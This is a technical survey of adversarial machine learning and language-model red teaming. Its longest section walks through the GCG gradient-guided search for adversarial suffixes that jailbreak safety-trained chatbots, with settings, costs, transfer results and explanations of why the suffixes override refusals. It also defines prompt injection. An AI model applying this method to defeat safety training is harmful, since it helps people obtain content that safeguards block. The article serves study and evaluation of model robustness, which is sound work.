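# Gradient-based adversarial prompts: what adversarial machine learning contributes to AI red teaming

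## Adversarial examples and red teaming: the two traditions

Adversarial machine learning studies how trained models behave when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. It centers on adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to make a model give an output its developer did not intend. In the usual illustration, someone alters a photograph's pixels so slightly that it looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier labels it as something absurd. Red teaming is a looser term that came to AI from military exercises and computer security. It means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, by hand or with automated tools. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, red teaming began with people typing prompts and reading the responses.

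For about a decade the two fields had little to do with each other, until GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appeared in 2023. GCG is an algorithm that uses a language model's gradients to search for text that defeats the model's safety training.

### Following the gradient of a classifier

Spam filters faced deliberate evasion early on. Spammers disguised words that the filters had learned to associate with spam and padded their messages with innocent ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, treated evasion as an optimisation problem. A classifier computes a score g(x) from a list of numbers x that describes a file, and labels the file malicious if the score is above zero. The attacker wants the lowest score possible within some distance of the original file. The gradient of g lists how fast the score rises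 or falls when each number in x changes a little, so the attacker can use it to choose changes that lower the score. Training a neural network relies on the same calculus, but adjusts the model's weights instead of the input.

Their test case was malware in PDF files. Each number in x counted how often a keyword occurred in the file, and the attacker could only add keywords, because deleting an object tends to corrupt a PDF. A linear classifier almost always let the malware through after five to ten additions. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. The attack succeeded once the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards the profile of legitimate PDFs. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, and many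 published defences that relied on such evidence have since been broken.

Biggio and colleagues also specified what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and researchers still do this. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. An attacker without the weights can still use a transfer attack, which involves building a surrogate model that they can inspect, computing an attack on it and using that attack against the real target. In the PDF test, the researchers trained surrogates on 100 files labeled by the target classifier. Evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge, though the attacker still knew the target's features and classifier type.

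The subject became famous through work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and set out to find the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label l to x + r, while keeping every pixel in the valid range. They solved this approximately by trading off the size of the change against the network's loss on the wrong label. (The loss, which training is designed to lower, is high when the network gives that label little probability.) AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all the altered photographs in their display "ostrich", after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

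Random noise fools a network much less effectively than computed changes do. On handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times stronger, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still labeled half of them correctly. So the directions of change that fool the network are rare, and an attacker needs the gradient, or something like it, to find them.

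Researchers did not at first know why such a small change was enough. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation based on linear models. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the sum shifts by about 0.8 for an image of 784 pixels and by 150 for an image of 150,000 values. Neural networks are not linear, but designers make them behave in nearly linear ways so that they are easy to train, and the paper argues that this is close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

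Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed set after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. One step reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right)$$

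Here x is the original image, xᵗ the current version, y the correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The set S contains the changes the attacker may make, in this case up to ε on each pixel. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, not its size.

The table shows one step for four pixels with invented values on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

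| Pixel | Original | Allowed range | Current value | Gradient of loss | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 92–108 | 107 | +0.031 | 109 | 108 |
| B | 150 | 142–158 | 145 | −0.004 | 143 | 143 |
| C | 200 | 192–208 | 203 | +0.012 | 205 | 205 |
| D | 252 | 244–255 | 254 | +0.020 | 256 | 255 |

Pixel A had already changed by almost the maximum allowed, so projection shortens its step. Pixel D's value stops at the top of the scale. Multiplying each pixel's net change by its gradient entry and adding the results gives an expected rise in the loss of about 0.083 from four pixels. A small colour picture has thousands of such values. The attacker repeats the step until the label flips or the loss stops rising. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss on that label instead.

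The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks computed against it during training. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried it with one-step attacks and cut a digit classifier's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim in a single formula, which for N training images comes to:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

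The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δᵢ that increases the loss most for image number i. The sum, divided by N, averages this worst-case loss over the images. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the average low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the results. If the worst-case loss is small for an image, no allowed change to it can fool the network. However, PGD only estimates the inner maximum. The researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found very similar loss values every time. This is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient methods will not find a much higher loss.

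On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Under a seven-step attack it got 50.0%, so a tester who stopped there would have thought the network more robust than it was. Against attacks computed on an independently trained copy, it got 64.2%. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so training for robustness lowered accuracy on them. The protection also extends only about as far as S. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded the ε used in training.

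### From pixels to tokens

A language model first has to turn its input text into numbers. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that typically holds tens of thousands of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. The model then looks up each token's embedding, the vector that represents it, in a table. The network processes the sequence of vectors and returns one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities for the next token, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

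NVIDIA's developer post *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes a language model, from an attacker's point of view, as a classifier with one class per token. The attacker can choose the words the reply should begin with and compute how their probability changes with the input embeddings. Up to this point, the method is the same as for images.

Then the attacker has to turn the result back into text. The equivalent step is easy for images, because pixel values sit on a fine grid of 256 levels and rounding to the nearest one barely disturbs the attack. Token embeddings are scattered points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the points between them don't correspond to any text.

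Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, token A is at (1, 0), token B is at (0, 1), and the gradient of the loss at A is (0.5, −1). To lower the loss, the attacker moves against the gradient. A step size of 0.2 leads to (0.9, 0.2), which is not the embedding of any token. The nearest token is still A, so rounding undoes the step. A much larger step may end up near B, but the gradient describes the loss close to A and may not predict the loss at B.

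Biggio and colleagues had met the same difficulty with their keyword counts. They noted that gradient descent in discrete spaces passes through points that correspond to no real object. Testing every valid neighbour would take too many queries, so they proposed choosing the neighbour whose change aligns best with the gradient, provided it actually lowers the objective. In the toy example, the swap from A to B is a move of (−1, 1), which should lower the loss by 1.5 according to the gradient, but the model must be run to check this. GCG applies much the same idea to whole vocabularies, using the gradient to propose swaps and running the model to test them.

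Text also differs from images in having no natural ε, which matters for defence because the set S in the min-max formula then has no obvious boundary. For images, a limit of eight levels per pixel has a clear rationale, since a person should not notice the change. But a swapped word is always visible, and a chatbot user may type anything.

### People and models as attackers

Red teaming of language models began in response to embarrassing failures. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. By 2022 developers were looking for such failures before release, and two papers from that year established the approach that later work followed.

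Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe how Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make a chatbot misbehave. After each message, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances per message to elicit a harmful reply, and their choices produced training data. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The project gathered 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with four kinds of safety measure, ranging from none to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model towards replies that people prefer). Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger. The models that were hardest to attack at every size generated sixteen replies and kept the two that a scoring model judged least harmful, though the safe replies were often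 just evasive.

The workers rated about 35% of their attacks a success. Other raters often disagreed. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, their Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement), rising to 0.49 when they only had to separate success from failure. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, a few of them by filling in the same template repeatedly. Human testers try only the attacks that occur to them, and none of these workers tried to get the models to write malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the published set contains no attacks of that type.

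*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) replaced the human attacker with a language model. One model writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier decides whether the answer is offensive. The target was a DeepMind chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that also wrote the questions. Prompted only for a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher produced half a million, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacking model for each offensive reply, raised the rate above 40% but made the questions much less varied. In that run, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible kept drawing offensive replies.

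Both papers deliberately set gradient methods aside. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions that users might really ask, and they objected that earlier adversarial examples looked arbitrary or unintelligible and had not revealed where or why models go wrong. Ganguli and colleagues called such examples "a different kind of attack". That position is fair if the worry is what a chatbot will say to the public, but much weaker if the worry is someone who wants a forbidden answer and will paste in any string that gets it.

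Attackers of that sort gave the field two more terms, jailbreak and prompt injection, which people often confuse. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model with an input that gets it to produce content it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, and these make it act against the user's wishes. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) includes a test in which the instructions sat in the middle of an ordinary encyclopaedia article that a search assistant retrieved. The paper also demonstrates an injection through a picture, which it distinguishes from the pixel attacks described above because the injected instructions act on the language part of the system, while a classic perturbation acts on the vision part.

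Neither term implies a method. A person can write a jailbreak by hand, or an optimiser can compute one. The survey *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lists adversarial attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections as tools a red team may use.

### Worst cases and likely cases

| | Adversarial machine learning | Red teaming by people | Red teaming by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
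| Goal | The worst input within a fixed set | Harmful replies of any kind | Many varied failures that a classifier can detect |
| Access | White-box, or a surrogate | A chat window | Inputs and outputs |
| Cost | One gradient computation per step; 7 to 100 steps per PGD run in Mądry and colleagues | About 1.50 to 1.90 dollars per conversation in Ganguli and colleagues | Computing time for attacker, target and classifier |
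| Allowed inputs | Any change up to ε per pixel | Whatever a person thinks of typing | Fluent questions |
| Measure of success | Accuracy that remains under attack | The attacker's own rating, plus a scoring model | Share of replies that the classifier flags |

The two traditions differ more in their goals than in their tools. If half a million generated questions produce no offensive reply, the developer learns that the chatbot is at low risk on questions like those. An adversarial robustness test checks whether any allowed input causes a failure, however unlikely anyone is to stumble on it. A model can do well on one test and terribly on the other. For example, the digit classifiers of 2013 tolerated a great deal of noise but failed on every image that an attacker had computed.

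The access requirements in the table determine who can run which test. A developer has the weights of its own model, so it can compute gradients. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot usually has only the chat window and must either work by trial and error or use a surrogate model.

### Counting successes

Work on jailbreaks mostly reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack achieves its stated goal. Lin and colleagues give the usual formula:

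$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i I(Q_i)$$

D is the set of test requests, Qᵢ is an attack on one of them, and I is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it does not.

An attack's success rate depends on what the tester counts as a trial and what counts as a success. Suppose an attack works one time in twenty. Its success rate is 5% if every attempt is counted separately, but 64% if the tester allows twenty independent tries per request and counts the request as broken when any of them works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, depend on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

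Deciding when I equals 1 is harder still. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five had developed their own. They then ran eight automatic evaluators from this literature on the same replies to GCG attacks. For 520 replies from Meta's Llama-3, the HarmBench benchmark's classifier gave a success rate of 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7%. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and got 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier had missed fake news and fake reviews that the researcher counted as successes. The moderation tool had flagged plain refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

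For the older Llama-2, the same two evaluators gave 4.4% and 3.5%, so Llama-3 would have looked safer than Llama-2 in a paper that used HarmBench's classifier and less safe in one that used OpenAI's tool. The human labels showed little difference between the two models, though they all came from one person. Large differences hold whichever evaluator is used. All eight evaluators scored an attack that edits the model's internal workings between 58 and 91 percentage points above GCG.

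## A gradient-guided search for adversarial suffixes

GCG followed six years of work on using gradients to search text. Most of that work targeted small classifiers, and some of it was unrelated to attacks. The methods all use gradients to find promising edits, a shortcut that Biggio and colleagues had proposed for keyword counts.

### From flipped characters to shared triggers

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a neural network that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four sections. To find the most damaging single change, HotFlip needs only one forward pass, which runs the model on the text and gives the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Without this method, an attacker could try every character at every position and run the classifier on each result. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps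 the best few partial solutions at each step and extends each one.

When allowed to change up to 10% of a story's characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 0.9 confidence on more than 90% of stories. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label of a story about Soweto's anniversary from World to Science and Technology. People coped much better, with the median accuracy of paid annotators on the same task dropping from 87.5% to 85.7%. Adversarial training on these attacks cut their success rate from 98% to 69%, while training on perturbed character embeddings, which don't correspond to real text, only cut it to 87%.

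Attacks that swapped whole words were harder, because swapping a word usually changes a sentence's meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps likely to preserve the meaning, they fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, avoided this problem by adding a few words to the input without changing the original text. They wanted the same words to work on every input, so their search averages the gradient over a batch of examples. It uses that average to shortlist the most promising tokens for each position, then runs the model with the shortlisted tokens to measure their actual loss. HotFlip had ranked its changes by the gradient estimate alone.

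One of their targets was a set of models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, putting the word "nobody" in front of the second reduced accuracy from about 90% to below 1%. This happened on all three models tested, including one that the researchers had not used to compute the trigger. They traced the failure to a known bias in the training data, which the models had learned as a rule of thumb. The attack therefore revealed why the models went wrong, although Perez and colleagues later objected that computed attacks rarely do so.

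Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They searched for a short prefix that would raise the probability of about thirty racist sentences they had written themselves. The resulting prefix made GPT-2 produce new racist text, whatever the user typed after it. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests, so the attack had no safeguard to overcome.

*AutoPrompt* (2020) uses the same search for a harmless purpose. It turns a classification task into a fill-in-the-blank exercise for a language model and looks for extra tokens, shared by all the prompts, that make the correct label the most likely answer. Computing its shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. The method steers the model only through its input, without changing its weights, and the input is also all that a chatbot user can control.

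### Estimating the effect of a swap

All four methods rank swaps with the same formula. To derive it, write the token at one position as a one-hot vector x, a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, in which the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The model turns x into an embedding by multiplying each token's embedding by its entry and adding up the results:

$$e = \sum_u x_u\, e_u$$

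With a one-hot vector, this simply picks out the embedding of the current token. But the formula also works for fractions, so the loss L has a gradient with respect to every entry of x, including the entries that are now 0. Replacing token a with token b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. If the loss were a straight line between the two, it would change by:

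$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a} = (e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

The second form follows from the chain rule, because each entry of x affects the loss only through the embedding e. The two-dimensional example in the previous section used this form to calculate an expected fall of 1.5.

The gradient ∇ₑL is the same for every replacement b, so one backward pass is enough to score the whole vocabulary, and each replacement then takes one dot product. The term for the current token a is also the same for every replacement at that position, so the attacker needs only the entries ∂L/∂x_b to rank them.

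The estimate is reliable only for small moves, and swapping one token for another can be a large move. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a standard bound to the error. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, the true loss can exceed the estimate by up to K/2 times the squared distance between the two embeddings, so doubling the distance quadruples this maximum error.

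A toy example with three tokens shows what can go wrong. Each token has an embedding (u, v), and the loss is 4 − u + (u² + v²)/4. The current token, A, is at the origin, where the gradient is (−1, 0).

| Token | Embedding | Estimated loss after the swap | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | (0, 0) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| C | (2, 3) | 2.00 | 5.25 |

B is the only swap that lowers the loss. The gradient estimate favours C, but C raises the loss because most of the move from A to C is in a direction where the loss looks flat at A and soon curves upwards. An attacker who chooses by the gradient alone will therefore make the suffix worse, and can avoid this by running the model on both B and C.

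Xu and colleagues regard this as a weakness in how GCG shortlists tokens, since a token can rank highly just because it is far away. Their method first shortlists the tokens closest to the downhill direction, then considers the size of the move. In the toy case, it would rank B above C. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the change raised the success rate of a GCG attack from 55% to 65% and reduced the average number of steps from 702 to 620. The success rates in that set of experiments are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about twenty test requests, so the gain may amount to two requests.

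### GCG step by step

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of search to chatbots with safety training in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the search optimises and that usually looks like gibberish. The suffix doesn't have to preserve any meaning, so the constraint that limited HotFlip's whole-word substitutions no longer applies.

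The search needs a numerical objective to minimize. Zou and colleagues based theirs on a target string that opens the reply by agreeing and restating the request: "Sure, here is", followed by whatever the user asked for. They reasoned that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably continue with the answer, an idea that writers of manual jailbreaks already relied on. An attacker who targeted a complete harmful answer would have to know it in advance and commit to it, even though many different answers would succeed.

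The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability of this opening. If the opening consists of tokens t₁ to t_H, then:

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{H}\log p(t_j \mid \text{prompt},\, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

Suppose the target has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. The model will produce all three with probability 0.0045, and the loss is 5.4. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.5. The first token or two often account for much of the loss, because the rest of the sentence is much more probable once the model has written "Sure, here is".

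Zou and colleagues restate the request in the target, rather than using the word "Sure" alone, to keep the reply on the subject. With "Sure" alone, the search could find a suffix that replaces the request. For example, a suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" a likely first word, but the model would then tell a joke instead of answering the original request.

In the published experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and each step of GCG went as follows.

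1. The program runs the model on the request, the current suffix and the target opening, and records the loss. At the start, the suffix is a meaningless filler such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. A backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions. This provides a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
3. For each position, the program shortlists the 256 tokens whose scores promise the largest fall in the loss.
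4. It creates 512 candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one swap, for which the program picks a position at random and then a token at random from that position's shortlist.
5. It runs the model on all 512 candidates to get their true losses.
6. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current suffix, and the next step begins.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the amount of work is:

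| | Per step | Over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Possible single swaps | 640,000 | 320 million |
| Swaps on the 20 shortlists | 5,120 | 2.56 million |
| Swaps tested by running the model | 512 | 256,000 |
| Gradient computations | 1 | 500 |

GCG therefore tests one of every 1,250 possible swaps. Testing all of them would still cover only the suffixes that differ from the current one in a single token. There are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, and no search can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

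The gradient ranks tokens within a position with little computation, but comparing swaps at different positions would also require the term for the current token, and the estimate is rough in any case. GCG therefore draws swaps at random from all positions in the fourth step, then chooses among them by their true loss. As published, the algorithm moves to the best of the 512 candidates even when all of them are worse than the current suffix. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, which may help the search escape a local minimum.

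AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. This seemingly small difference mattered enough to surprise Zou and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that, with a shortlist of 256 replacements per position, a step confined to one position allows at most 256 different swaps, however many the attacker is willing to test. If none of them helps, the step makes no progress.

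Running times depend on the hardware. Xu and colleagues measured 5.7 seconds per step for a close variant of GCG with 256 candidates on one data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 500 steps take about 48 minutes. This is practical for a developer that wants to test its own model on a few hundred requests, but far slower than typing a prompt.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, GCG scales each request's gradient to the same length so that none dominates, then adds up the gradients and the losses over all the requests. The researchers found it best to begin with one request and add the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. With 25 requests, one step takes 12,800 runs of the model, compared with 512 for a single request.

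### What the first experiments found

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two chatbots from 2023 that have long been superseded. Vicuna-7B is a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Meta had put Llama-2-7B-Chat through several rounds of red teaming and safety training. For the tests, the researchers wrote AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings.

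For the strings, an attack succeeded only if the model reproduced the string exactly. For the instructions, it succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, and sometimes a person had to judge whether it had. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and method | Exact string, one at a time | One suffix per instruction | One suffix for 25 instructions | The same suffix on 100 new instructions |
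|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

(The figure for strings on Llama-2 is 55% in the paper's text but 57% in its table.) Two older methods that optimise mixtures of tokens produced no exact strings on either model, and their success rate on the instructions was never above 11%.

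On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG on the instructions, so GCG's advantage is mainly on the exact strings and on Llama-2. The strings are the stricter test of the optimiser because the suffix has to control about 16 tokens of output on average, and no judge is needed to decide whether it succeeded.

The researchers computed one suffix on 25 instructions, then attached it unchanged to 100 instructions the search had never used, and Llama-2 complied with 84% of them. A person with no knowledge of gradients could have pasted it in. Surprisingly, the shared suffix did much better on Llama-2 than suffixes computed separately for each instruction, which worked only 56% of the time. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a search on a single instruction can produce the target opening in some narrow way that does not lead to an answer, while a suffix that has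 to work for 25 instructions cannot.

Zou and colleagues also got their suffixes to work on several commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen, which made the paper famous.

### Why a string of gibberish works

How the algorithm works doesn't explain why 20 meaningless tokens can undo a model's safety training. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) give the most detailed account so far in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to compute 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single harmful instruction, on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They then tried the suffixes on 741 instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on between 20% and 60%.

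To see what the suffixes were doing, the researchers looked at attention, the operation that lets a language model's representation at one position draw on earlier positions. A suffix can influence what comes later only through attention. The chat software inserts a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the reply, and the model forms the first word of its reply from the last of these tokens.

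The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the markers, leaving everything else in place. Nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text, such as the opening of the reply, only occasionally made a difference. To test whether blocking attention to the markers worked only by preventing the word "Sure", they wrote the agreeable opening into the reply themselves and repeated the block. For most suffixes, this still stopped more than 60% of the attacks, so the suffix does more than supply the first few words.

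They also ran the experiment in reverse. They took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same instruction, and copied the attention outputs at the marker tokens from the successful run into the failed one. The model then complied in most cases, even though the prompt still contained the failed attack.

To measure how much of the attention output comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score:

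$$D = \frac{Y_{\text{suffix}}\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

Here Y is the vector that attention adds to the representation at the last marker, and Y_suffix is the part that comes from the suffix. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1), then Y is (4, 0), and the suffix's score is 12/16, or 0.75. The scores of all the parts add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, and in some layers they accounted for nearly all of the attention output. The harmful instruction contributed almost nothing from the early layers onwards. On this account, very little information about what makes the request objectionable has reached the last marker by the time the model starts its reply.

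Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more instructions. In the layer with the strongest relationship, the rank correlation across 350 suffixes was a moderate 0.55 (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The correlation persisted when the researchers looked only at attempts the model had refused, so it does not simply reflect successful attacks looking different inside the model.

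Changing the mechanism and measuring the effect gives better evidence. When the researchers shrank the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the markers, the success rate of a set of GCG attacks dropped from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, to 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two points. The attacks predated the change, though, and an attacker who knew about it could search for suffixes that get round it.

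The blocking and copying experiments are strong evidence that GCG suffixes act through the marker tokens on Gemma2-2B. The evidence for other models is weaker, since the researchers repeated only some of the tests on two of them, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. They also measured the strength of the suffix's contribution but not its content, so their account explains how the suffix gains control of the reply and only partly explains why the model then complies.

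The missing part may be a "refusal direction" in a model's internal activations. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed this direction by averaging the activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then taking the difference between the two averages. Removing the direction from the activations largely stopped open chat models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless questions, such as one about the benefits of yoga. A suffix that keeps the instruction from reaching the last marker might well leave this direction inactive. Ben-Tov and colleagues consider this connection plausible but leave it for others to examine.

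Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, searched for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction. They kept GCG's search but replaced its token-forcing loss with a measure of how active the refusal direction is, and ran it for 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Targeting the direction across all layers and positions produced replies without a standard refusal phrase 91% of the time, compared with 84% for targeting a single layer and position and 76% for ordinary GCG. They suggest that refusal is spread throughout the model rather than located in one place, but acknowledge that the broader measure may simply give the optimiser more information to use.

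Results from two other judges in the same experiment, classifiers that assess whether a reply is actually harmful, undermine this reading. None of the suffixes scored above 9% on either classifier, and ordinary GCG scored zero on both. Without any suffix, 39% of replies already lacked a refusal phrase, and the classifiers rated none of these as harmful. So the suffixes mostly changed how Llama-2 worded its replies. Directly removing the refusal direction from the activations gave scores of 54% and 62% on the two classifiers. This supports the claim that the direction matters for refusal, but it doesn't show that successful GCG suffixes work by suppressing it.

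### Larger and newer models, and stricter judges

Most reports on how GCG performs against later models have the same problem judging success. The simplest check counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This gives the attack credit for a compliant opening, which is what the token-forcing loss optimises for. Xu and colleagues describe replies that start with the target opening and then decline to help, and others that name a dangerous program but write a safe one.

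In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same attacks with the phrase check and with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that judged whether each reply was harmful. The table compares their AdvBench figures with figures from two other studies.

| Source | Model | Attack | No refusal phrase | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GCG, 200 steps | 93.3% | 62.6% (GPT-4o) |
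| Tan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | GCG, 200 steps | 68.7% | 39.9% (GPT-4o) |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | GCG, 200 steps | Not usable | 4.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Cakar and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | GCG, 200 steps, one shared suffix | 76% | 0% (two classifiers) |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | GCG, recommended settings | Not reported | 54% (phrase check, then GPT-4, then a person) |

The phrase check did not work on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the model seldom used the listed phrases even when it did not comply.

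The choice of judge can also make an attack seem to have improved when it hasn't. Tan and colleagues tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to try to escape dead ends. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% as measured by the phrase check, but the difference was within the margin of error when GPT-4o judged the responses.

Even with strict judges, the results for Llama-2 are hard to reconcile. Xu and colleagues' 54% is close to the 56% that Zou and colleagues had reported for suffixes tailored to individual requests. But Cakar and colleagues got 0% with their classifiers, and Wan and colleagues got 4.4% with a HarmBench classifier. The experiments differ in the number of steps, the requests, the judge and whether all requests share a suffix, so it is impossible to say how much each difference affects the results.

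Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, and suggest that a larger model's loss is a more rugged function of the input, which makes the search more likely to get stuck. Their three models are weak evidence for this conclusion, because they come from three developers with different safety training, and only the largest reasons before it answers. The searches were also short. Each attack tested 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 runs of the model, which is less than a tenth of what Zou and colleagues had used, so a larger model may just need a longer search.

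The attack also succeeded more often when Tan and colleagues asked for harmful computer code. As judged by GPT-4o, its success rate rose from 4.0% to 12.3% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.9% to 63.4% on Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers suspect that models have more trouble recognising harmful intent in a programming task, such as a script that deletes a server's audit logs.

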